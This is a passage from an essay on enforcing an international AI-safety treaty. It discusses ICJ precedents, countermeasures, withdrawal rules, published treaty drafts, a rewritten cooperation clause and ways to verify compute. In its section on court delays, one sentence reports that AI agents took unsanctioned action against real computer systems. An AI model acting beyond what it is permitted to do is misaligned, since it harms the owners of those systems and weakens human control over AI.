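The winning state may also want a guarantee that the breach will not happen again. The Court seldom orders one, because it presumes that a state will respect a judgment against it. The Court did order guarantees in the Myanmar judgment, and EJIL: Talk! notes that this presumption is missing from it. The Court considered the type of duty, the gravity of the breach and the risk of repetition, and pointed to Myanmar's persistent denial that any harm had occurred. The Court would be much more likely to presume compliance from a government that had merely stalled in AI talks.

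The best-known order to negotiate came in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case between Hungary and Slovakia. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build two linked dams on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo on the Czechoslovak side and Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary stopped work in 1989 after environmental protests. Czechoslovakia had nearly finished its part, and in October 1992 it diverted most of the river into a canal on its own territory to run the Gabčíkovo power station alone. Slovakia inherited the project when Czechoslovakia split up, and Hungary and Slovakia took the dispute to the ICJ in 1993.

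In 1997 the Court found that Hungary had no right to abandon the works and that Czechoslovakia had no right to put its own diversion into operation. It held that the treaty was still in force and ordered Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate in good faith about how to achieve the treaty's aims, taking account of the dam that now existed and of newer environmental standards. If they did not agree within six months, either could ask for a further judgment.

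Negotiators drafted an agreement in early 1998, but it allowed for a second dam in Hungary and set off new protests there. The Hungarian government lost an election that May, and its successor dropped the draft. Slovakia asked the Court for a further judgment in September 1998. The two countries kept talking, and the Court never ruled on the request, which Slovakia withdrew in 2017. The Gabčíkovo plant still produces electricity, and Hungary never built the dam at Nagymaros.

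The order produced no agreement in twenty years. The judgment still had some value, since it settled who had broken the law and the two countries managed the river peacefully afterwards. But Slovakia, like Uruguay, kept what it had built. A state that had gained an AI lead by breaking a duty to negotiate would welcome an order to negotiate, because it could keep the lead during the talks.

A treaty can give a court better options by specifying the consequences of a breach. In the Myanmar case, the Court could order restitution, including the safe return of displaced Rohingya, because the wrong and its victims were clear. IIMM's *ICJ*, a summary by the UN's investigators for Myanmar, explains that the Court gave Myanmar two years to report on that restitution and on compensation.

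### Seven years for a judgment

A ruling on a particular training run would probably arrive after the model was obsolete. The Gambia's case took seven years from filing to judgment, Bolivia's against Chile more than five, and the pulp mills case nearly four. The Court took almost two and a half years just to decide that it would not hear the Marshall Islands. When The Gambia filed in November 2019, OpenAI had just published the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write a few plausible paragraphs. By the time of the judgment, AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real computer systems, and the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

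The ICJ can order provisional measures while a case is pending. It must first find that it appears to have jurisdiction, that the rights claimed are plausible, and that irreparable harm could occur before its final decision. It held in 2001 that these orders are binding. It can also issue them quickly. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2020), it issued its order ten weeks after the filing, and in 2022 it ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine less than three weeks after Ukraine filed its case.

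A court might not stop a training run while a case is pending. In May 2006 Argentina asked the ICJ to halt construction of the pulp mills, and in July the Court refused by fourteen votes to one. It saw no imminent threat of irreparable damage, and said Uruguay was building at its own risk because the Court could still order changes later. An AI developer's government would make the same argument about a model that could later be deleted.

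The complaining state could reply that gaining information can do irreversible harm, as the ITLOS chamber accepted in Ghana's case. Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible, because nobody can recall them. A request to stop a release would therefore be stronger than one to stop training, and a request to stop building a data centre would be the weakest.

States can still disobey a fast order, however. Russia ignored the 2022 order. The 2020 order required Myanmar to preserve evidence, and the Court found in 2026 that Myanmar had failed to do so, too late to recover whatever was lost. A fast order is most useful when the government is still undecided, or when a company, a parliament or a domestic court in that country might act on it.

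### Pressure without a court

States that cannot take a dispute to court can still protect their own rights, within limits. The mildest response is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as refusing to sell advanced chips to a country that has no right to buy them. A stronger response is a countermeasure, an act that would normally break international law but is lawful because it responds to another state's breach and aims to end it.

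In 1978 the United States and France argued over whether Pan Am could move Paris-bound passengers to a smaller plane in London. French police stopped passengers from leaving the plane in Paris, and the United States prepared to ban some Air France flights to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal ruled that the planned ban was lawful. It also held that a state may take countermeasures while negotiations continue, although it should take care not to escalate the dispute.

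The International Law Commission has since set out the conditions for countermeasures. The injured state must first demand compliance, and normally give notice and offer to negotiate. Its countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and must not involve force or violate basic human rights. Lawyers still disagree about whether uninjured states may take countermeasures too.

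These conditions would restrict how Arcadia could respond if its rival Ruritania broke a limit on training runs. An oversized run of its own would be harder to justify, because Arcadia also owes the limit to the other parties, who have done nothing wrong, and it could not undo what its laboratories learned. Arcadia would have a stronger case for no longer sharing test results with Ruritania or for suspending a promise to supply it with chips, since either measure would affect mainly Ruritania and could end as soon as Ruritania complied.

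Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if one state commits a material breach of a treaty, the other parties can also unanimously suspend or end it. A breach is material if the state repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. A single party can suspend the treaty if the breach radically changes every party's position, an exception that the International Law Commission designed with disarmament treaties in mind. A secret training run far above an agreed limit would probably qualify. Missing one meeting would not, but refusing to negotiate at all might, if the treaty made later limits the main purpose of joining.

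Suspending a treaty punishes the violator by releasing the other parties from its limits, so it often destroys what the treaty was protecting. In 2019 the United States suspended and then left the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles because Russia had deployed a banned missile. The American complaint was well founded, but afterwards neither country was under any limit on medium-range missiles.

A compliance committee is better suited to smaller failures. The ozone treaty's committee mostly helps governments that want to comply, whereas one branch of the Kyoto Protocol's committee could impose penalties. In April 2008 it barred Greece from trading emissions credits because its system for reporting emissions was inadequate. Greece improved the system and regained its trading rights in November, much sooner than any court could have acted. The penalty worked because Greece valued those rights.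 But Canada, which faced possible penalties for missing its target, left Kyoto. An AI treaty's committee would need to be able to withhold something similarly valuable to members, such as access to shared safety research or licensed chips.

### Conciliation in the Timor Sea

In March 2002, two months before East Timor (also called Timor-Leste) became independent, Australia changed its declaration at the ICJ to exclude disputes over maritime boundaries. It also opted out of binding settlement of such disputes under the law of the sea convention. East Timor wanted a boundary halfway between the two coasts, giving it a much larger share of the oil and gas. Australia was far richer and had little reason to agree. In 2006 the two governments signed a treaty that postponed the boundary question for fifty years.

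But under the law of the sea convention, a state that opts out of binding settlement must still accept conciliation. A commission hears both sides and recommends a solution, which the parties are free to reject. In April 2016, Timor-Leste became the first state to start this procedure, against Australia. Australia objected that their 2006 treaty ruled it out. The five commissioners unanimously rejected the objection that September and gave themselves a year to finish.

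The commissioners spent most of that year in confidential meetings, often with one delegation at a time. To build trust, Timor-Leste ended the 2006 treaty, with Australia's agreement, and dropped two arbitrations, one over alleged Australian spying on its cabinet. The commissioners then proposed their own ideas for a compromise. The governments agreed on the central points in August 2017 and signed a boundary treaty in March 2018, less than two years after the process began. The seabed boundary mostly follows the halfway line. Timor-Leste will receive 70 or 80 percent of the government revenue from the largest gas field, depending on where the pipeline goes.

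Conciliation worked although nobody could force Australia to accept the result, but Australia also had reasons to cooperate. In July 2016 it had urged China to respect an arbitral award on the South China Sea, and its own conciliation hearing opened in public a few weeks later. Ignoring a procedure under the same convention would have looked hypocritical.

A dispute over AI limits would be harder to settle this way, because states would stand to lose military advantage, which is harder to divide than the revenue Australia stood to lose. Conciliators, like mediators, would still see each side's real offers in private. The United States and China would also agree much more readily to a recommendation they could reject than to a binding judgment.

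### Ways out of a treaty

Most arms control treaties let a state withdraw. Under Article X of the NPT, a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council.

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993, when the IAEA was demanding access to two suspected nuclear sites. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it needed to give only the one remaining day of notice. That reading is doubtful, because it would let a state suspend its withdrawal indefinitely and then leave without the warning that the notice period is meant to give. The NPT's members never agreed on whether North Korea had left. North Korea tested a nuclear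 weapon in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions a few days later.

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws from a treaty remains responsible for breaches it committed while bound by it. A court can also keep a case that another state files before the withdrawal takes effect. Colombia withdrew from the Pact of Bogotá in 2012, on a year's notice, after a judgment it disliked. Nicaragua filed a new case the day before the withdrawal took effect, and the ICJ accepted jurisdiction. The length of the notice period therefore matters. A government that could leave an AI treaty in three months could finish preparing a forbidden training run during the notice period and start it lawfully on the day it left.

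Governments can also stay in a treaty and rely on an exception for national security. How far a tribunal can review that decision depends heavily on the treaty's wording. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the ICJ reviewed whether American measures were "necessary" to protect essential security interests, as the treaty required. It contrasted this with the main world trade agreement, which allows a state to take action "which it considers necessary". In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel held that Russia had to invoke even that looser phrase in good faith and during a real emergency, though it accepted that Russia had done so. The United States rejects any such review. If an AI treaty used the looser phrase, a government could exempt its most important laboratories, and a tribunal could review only whether it was being honest.

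A state may argue instead that circumstances have changed. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows this argument only if the change was unforeseen, concerned an essential basis of the parties' consent, and radically transformed the duties still to be performed. Hungary made this argument about the Danube dams, citing the end of communism, the project's reduced economic value and new environmental knowledge. The ICJ rejected it because these changes had not radically transformed the parties' duties, and new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen.

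The argument would be even weaker in an AI treaty, because everyone who signs one expects the technology to change quickly. Suppose developers found a way to train dangerous models on ordinary computers. A limit on large training runs would become much less useful but no harder to obey, so the change would not meet the test.

### Do great powers ignore courts?

Many people doubt that any of this would matter to Washington or Beijing. The political scientist Graham Allison argued in 2016 that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted an international ruling that it thought infringed its sovereignty or security. A day later an arbitral tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China refused to accept the award. The United States likewise rejected the 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, and vetoed a resolution calling for compliance when Nicaragua went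 to the Security Council. The Council couldn't enforce an AI ruling against any of its five permanent members either, because each has a veto.

Smaller states can also be defiant. A week after the Myanmar judgment, the country's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, said his government would not comply with the ruling's "inappropriate" aspects, as AFP reported in *Myanmar won't comply with 'inappropriate' parts of genocide ruling* (2026).

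Allison's claim is roughly right about rulings that require a government to immediately sacrifice something it considers vital, and the United States and China increasingly see AI as vital. But it leaves out compliance that is late, partial or disguised as something else. In 2013 Russia seized a Greenpeace ship, the *Arctic Sunrise*, and refused to take part in the case the Netherlands brought. It still released the crew and the ship within months of an order from ITLOS, under an amnesty and other domestic decisions, and in 2019 it paid the Netherlands €2.7 million in a settlement. Britain at first dismissed the ICJ's 2019 advisory opinion on the Chagos Islands, then signed a treaty in 2025 that would hand the islands to Mauritius. In 2003 the United States lifted its steel tariffs after it lost at the World Trade Organization and the European Union threatened to retaliate against about $2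 billion of American exports.

In these cases the government lost less by complying than by continuing to resist. The same could be true of an order to resume talks, send a notification or let a committee read some test results, but it would not be true of an order to delete a country's best model.

Evidence on reputation is less clear. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted a duty not to restrict certain international payments were much less likely to restrict them, apparently because breaking the promise would alarm investors. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most of those governments had been ready to comply beforehand, so the treaty had revealed their intentions more than it had changed them. Her objection is serious and applies to AI as well, because the states most willing to accept a strict duty would be those that needed it least.

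Reputation should matter more to a government that still wants something from the states watching its conduct. The United States and China both hope to sell their AI systems abroad, and a tribunal's finding that either had concealed a dangerous model would give foreign buyers a reason to hesitate. The risk of such a finding would do much less to restrain a government that expected the concealed model to give it a decisive military advantage.

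## Clauses an AI safety treaty could use

A treaty can rely on inspectors and control over chips where reputation is too weak to restrain a government. Researchers' proposals for such treaties are much stricter than anything governments have discussed, but they show what precise duties on AI would look like.

### Three proposals

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete treaty of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that superintelligence, AI far better than humans at every mental task, would cause human extinction if developers built it with current methods.

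Their draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than some leading open models had needed by 2025. Runs above 10^22 operations need written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors on site. The draft also prohibits research that would make training much more efficient. States must keep their AI chips in registered data centres, except those in clusters no more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

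Scholefield and colleagues (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty that would let developers exceed a compute threshold only under close oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and of each developer's security and management, and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

Finke proposes a five-year compute limit and looked at how eight earlier treaties end. None of them lists what the parties must achieve before they can safely end it. Finke wants the conditions for raising an AI limit to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval, and above all to track the real risk. But Finke also warns that a state with too little freedom to leave is more likely to break the agreement.

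| Duty | Kind | Where good faith matters |
|---|---|---|
| Permit no training run above 10^24 operations (Scher and colleagues) | Result | Hardly anywhere, since a run either exceeds the limit or does not |
| Register large chip clusters within 120 days and update the register every 90 days (Scher and colleagues) | Result | Hardly anywhere |
| Make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales and detect new clusters (Scher and colleagues) | Conduct | In judging whether the effort was real |
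| Answer another state's concern within five days (Scher and colleagues) | Result for the deadline, conduct for the answer | In judging whether the answer explains anything |
| Submit the largest models to audits (Scholefield and colleagues) | Result for the audit, conduct for the assessment of risk | In deciding which risks are unacceptable |
| Agree within five years on conditions for raising the limit (Finke) | Neither, unless the text adds a duty to negotiate | Nowhere until the text adds that duty |

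Most duties in the Scher draft have numbers and dates, so a complaining state would rarely have to argue about good faith. The main exception is the approval of medium-sized runs, because the draft does not limit an inspector's grounds for refusal. Good faith would bar an American inspector from refusing every Chinese run without reading the application. Good faith would matter even more in Finke's plan, which depends entirely on a later negotiation but does not oblige anyone to negotiate.

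The Scher draft also needs legal editing. It mostly uses the present tense, as in "Each Party does not develop", and only sometimes "shall". A court would probably still find it binding because it has articles on withdrawal and amendment, but using "shall" throughout would keep states from citing the present tense to argue otherwise.

The draft's dispute rules are fast but weak against the United States and China, the two states that matter most. A state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours. If its answer does not settle the matter, the complaint goes to an Executive Council, which initially consists of those two states and decides by consensus. Each could therefore block a finding against itself or a surprise inspection of its own sites.

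To make up for this, the draft lets any party take "Protective Actions", including military strikes, against a state that breaks the rules, even one that never joined. This is the legally weakest part of the draft, because the UN Charter prevails over other treaties and many governments reject the idea that a state may use force in self-defence before an attack is imminent.

A withdrawal clause could require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Finke recommends only four months' notice, roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider started catching up. The longer period protects the remaining members better. But a departing state would have strong reasons to keep its chips, and a government that took seriously the duty to surrender them might never join.

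### Rebuilding a weak sentence

The United States and China show no sign of accepting limits like these. A first treaty is more likely to contain a sentence such as this one:

> Parties shall endeavour to cooperate to reduce risks from advanced AI.

Existing treaties contain many such sentences. The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement of 2025, as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), provides that during a pandemic each state "shall endeavour, as appropriate," to publish the terms of its contracts for vaccines and other supplies, in accordance with its own law and policies. "Shall" makes the AI sentence binding, but one perfunctory meeting a year would probably satisfy it, and only a government that refused all contact would clearly be in breach.

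The first improvement is to say what the cooperation is about and what it is for:

> 1. The Parties shall negotiate a protocol to prevent AI models from causing mass deaths. The negotiations shall cover limits on training runs above the compute threshold in Annex 1, and inspections of data centres.

Under this wording, a government that refuses to discuss inspections is in breach, whereas before it could have offered to cooperate on medical AI instead. The clause does not need the words "in good faith", because Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already requires parties to perform their treaties in good faith. The clause also avoids the word "conclude", because no state can conclude a protocol alone.

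> 2. The Secretariat shall convene a first meeting within 90 days of this treaty's entry into force, and another every three months. Each Party shall send a delegation with authority to negotiate.

Missing the meeting now proves a breach, unless the absent state has a good excuse. The duty falls on each state separately, so a state that attends has complied even if its rival stays away.

A delegation can still attend every meeting and say nothing, which the next paragraph addresses:

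> 3. Each Party shall submit written proposals on limits and on inspections within six months of the first meeting. Within 60 days of receiving a proposal that at least five Parties support, each Party shall accept the proposal, offer changes, or explain which parts it rejects and why.

A state would breach the clause by staying silent or by answering "no" without giving a reason. The five-party rule keeps small delegations from being overwhelmed by paperwork. A government could still give an empty reason, such as "national interest", and the duty of good faith would matter most in such cases. A tribunal could compare the reason with the proposal and with the government's statements elsewhere.

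> 4. For 12 months from the first meeting, each Party shall prohibit by law any training run above the threshold, including one already under way. It shall enforce the prohibition and conduct no such run itself.

Under this standstill, a state is in breach if it has no such law on the day of the first meeting or if its own laboratory exceeds the threshold. If a private company secretly breaks the law, the state is responsible only if it enforced the law carelessly. Governments would need to prepare the legislation before ratifying, which would delay ratification.

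Negotiators may take years to agree on limits, and states can reduce some risks without waiting for them:

> 5. Every year, each Party shall publish a plan to reduce the risks from models developed or trained in its territory. The plan shall set out measures, deadlines and a responsible authority. No plan shall be weaker than the previous one. Each Party shall make best efforts to carry out its plan.

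Anyone can check whether a plan exists and names an authority. A weaker plan would also be a breach, though governments will argue about what counts as weaker. The last sentence creates an ordinary obligation of conduct, but a tribunal could measure the government's efforts against the deadlines the government set for itself.

> 6. Every year, seven independent experts shall review each Party's plan and its record in the negotiations, and publish their findings. Each Party shall give them the documents they request, under the secrecy rules in Annex 2, and answer their recommendations within 90 days. If a seat stays empty for 60 days, the UN Secretary-General shall fill it.

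Under these clauses, a state would breach the treaty by withholding documents or ignoring a recommendation, but it could reject a recommendation after considering it. The rule on empty seats would stop states from blocking a dispute commission by refusing to appoint members, as three governments did in 1950.

The text still gives a state that benefits from delay no reason to finish. A default rule would change that:

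> 7. From the end of the period in paragraph 4 until a protocol enters into force, the threshold in Annex 1 shall be a ceiling on training runs and shall double every year. Each Party shall prohibit by law, and shall not itself conduct, any run above the ceiling.

A government is in breach if it trains a model above the ceiling or has no law against such training, so if the talks fail, nobody has to prove whose fault it was. The ceiling also applies between agreement on a protocol and its ratification, a gap that lasted eight years for Kyoto's second round of climate limits.

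The seven paragraphs would still need a jurisdiction clause and a withdrawal period longer than the time it takes to prepare a forbidden run.

### Evidence that inspectors and records can supply

Ordinary paperwork would prove most breaches of the first three paragraphs. The secretariat should log the date of every proposal and reply and keep signed minutes, because governments often disagree later about who refused what. Each government should also keep a record of how it considered each proposal or recommendation. Japan lost the whaling case partly because it had no such record.

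Proving a breach of the standstill or the ceiling requires technical evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately, with cameras to show that none leave. Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. One method, compute accounting, requires the operator to record everything its chips do. Inspectors check a sample of these records, for example by rerunning a declared job, and then calculate whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a forbidden run.

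Inspectors would have little margin for error. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, or roughly 280,000 hours of chip time. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. To rule out a forbidden run, inspectors would have to account for 96 percent of those hours in that month, and for more than 99 percent over a year, since an operator could spread the run out. Scher and Thiergart point out that several data centres could also share one run. They suggest slowing the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can still answer users' questions but cannot efficiently train a large model together.

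Secrecy limits all of this. A company will not let a rival state's inspectors copy its code, and rerunning a job requires a computer that both sides trust not to leak. Armies and intelligence agencies will want to exclude their data centres altogether. The Scher draft would allow fewer physical visits and more automatic monitoring at sensitive sites.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip, which could confirm that the chip had followed agreed rules without revealing anything else. Two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Testers would also examine a sample of finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand and 1,000 devices had been sabotaged, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least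 one. That is useful as a deterrent but leaves a lot of doubt. The technology is not ready. Scher and Thiergart say the same of the vast majority of methods they review, though more access for inspectors can often replace missing technology.

People can reveal information that machines cannot, such as a government's secret instructions to its negotiators. The Scher draft protects whistleblowers, including public officials, who report violations, and it obliges states to offer them asylum. If the treaty made stalling the talks a violation, these protections could in principle cover an official who revealed an order to stall, but few governments would accept that.

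Existing case law helps a complaining state only partly. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the place where the mines lay. But when Britain cited secrecy and refused to produce naval orders, the Court drew no conclusion against it. An AI treaty should therefore specify the consequences of a refusal. It could allow a state to withhold secret documents from its rival but not from a neutral expert. If the state refused to show them even to the expert, the tribunal could infer that they would hurt the state's case. States could also copy a rule from the missile treaties that forbids deliberate concealment from satellites and other remote monitoring. A state that deliberately hid a data centre from such monitoring would then be in breach even if nobody learned what was inside.

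### The pandemic treaty that nobody can sign yet

The Pandemic Agreement is a recent test of leaving the hardest question for later. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted it on 20 May 2025, after three years of negotiation. Developing countries wanted a guaranteed share of vaccines and medicines in return for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens. Article 12 sets up a system for this exchange. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers must give the WHO access to a target of 20 percent of their production, at least half of it as a donation. The Agreement leaves the rest of the system's rules to an annex.

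In its resolution, WHO (2025), the Assembly told a working group to submit the annex by the Assembly's next session, in May 2026. No state can sign the Agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex. Greenup and Morich (2025) note in *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* that 60 states must then join before the Agreement enters into force, which could take years.

The working group missed its deadline. On 1 May 2026, governments agreed to ask for another year, or less if a special session could adopt the annex in 2026 (WHO, 2026). At the September round they still had not agreed on what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that some delegations saw no reason to rush. After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, said there had been considerable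 progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The target is now May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

Part of the dispute over the pandemic agreement's annex was about wording. Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New 'Method'* quotes Namibia's objection to a text that uses "shall" for duties to share pathogens but "options" for duties to share benefits. The European Union worried that strict terms would discourage research and keep companies from taking part. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* argues that the main text made the annex harder to negotiate because it contained no firm commitments on sharing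 technology, so those disputes came back. This seems likely, since postponing a dispute does not shrink it and each side enters the second negotiation knowing what it failed to get in the first.

No state broke the law by missing the deadline, because the resolution gave the task to the working group and only invited governments to propose text. But the procedural duties in paragraphs 2 and 3 of the rebuilt AI clause would probably not have saved the annex. The delegations met regularly, and the South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, says its side put forward concrete proposals. The talks lacked a way to decide the disputed points. Colombia had suggested voting on them, and no default rule discouraged delay.

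Making signature wait for the annex protects developing countries from having to share pathogens while they wait for a promise of vaccines. Under the NPT, by contrast, the states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections and are still waiting for disarmament. But the wait also means that the uncontroversial parts of the Agreement, such as national plans to detect outbreaks, are not in force. An AI treaty could avoid this by introducing its obligations in stages. National plans and reporting could begin at once for everyone, while countries without frontier developers would open their data centres to inspectors only once the leading states had accepted limits.

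### What stricter clauses cost

Every paragraph added to the weak sentence gives some government a reason not to sign. The standstill and the ceiling would most burden the leading AI states, whose membership matters most. If negotiators have to give something up, they should drop those two clauses (paragraphs 4 and 7) before paragraphs 2, 3 and 5, which require meetings, written answers and published plans. An honest government can easily meet those requirements, and they account for most of the breaches that other states could prove from documents alone. But a treaty without the standstill and the ceiling would not slow down any training run.

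A fixed compute threshold would quickly become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much compute when the treaty began. The rebuilt text therefore puts the threshold in an annex, which the parties could update without ratification, as the ozone treaty's parties do with their limits. The Scher draft goes further by letting the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, though the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

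A definition based on what a model can do would go out of date more slowly, but it is hard to apply in time. The same draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised run above its limits is aimed at building superintelligence. A slightly wrong numerical limit that is easy to check is usually better than an accurate definition that nobody can check, provided that someone has the power to correct the limit.

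A different danger of default rules is that they favour whichever state prefers the default. In the Scher draft, the limits stay in place unless the Executive Council agrees to change them, so a state that is behind in AI could veto every relaxation, even after researchers had solved the safety problems. Finke's plan instead favours a state that wants the treaty to expire.

The doubling ceiling in paragraph 7 is meant to make both sides uncomfortable. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the training compute of frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so the ceiling would hold back the leader. But it would rise every year, so a state that was behind could not use it to freeze its rival. The right rate is a guess, and the parties might need to revise it. The ceiling also puts no pressure on a country whose laboratories are far below it, so that country could block a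 protocol without suffering any consequence. The parties could prevent this by letting a large majority adopt the protocol, as long as it included the states with the largest developers.

### The case for starting without a treaty

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They suggest working towards the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and note that arms control has usually developed this way. A non-binding text also has practical advantages. An American president could agree to one without the Senate, and it could take effect the same day. Governments could try a reporting format or a definition of an AI incident and change it after six months if it worked badly. They may also reveal more if a mistake in a report would not break the law.

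Non-binding steps have sometimes achieved a lot. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush and then the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. The withdrawals began within months, without a treaty. But the two sides did not agree on inspections, and the United States later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange voluntary reports, but this worked less well, since for decades most members did not send them.

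A non-binding start is probably the only realistic one for the United States and China. They could put the substance of paragraphs 2, 3 and 5 into a joint declaration, with "will" in place of "shall" and a sentence saying it creates no legal obligations. They would then have a year of dated proposals, written refusals and published plans, which would show each whether the other was serious before either accepted a limit. The declaration should also set a date for deciding whether to turn it into a treaty. Otherwise, a government that never wanted limits could point to the declaration for years as proof that it was already cooperating.

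If the leading states wanted countries without frontier developers to admit inspectors or give up access to advanced chips, a declaration alone would be a poor offer in return.
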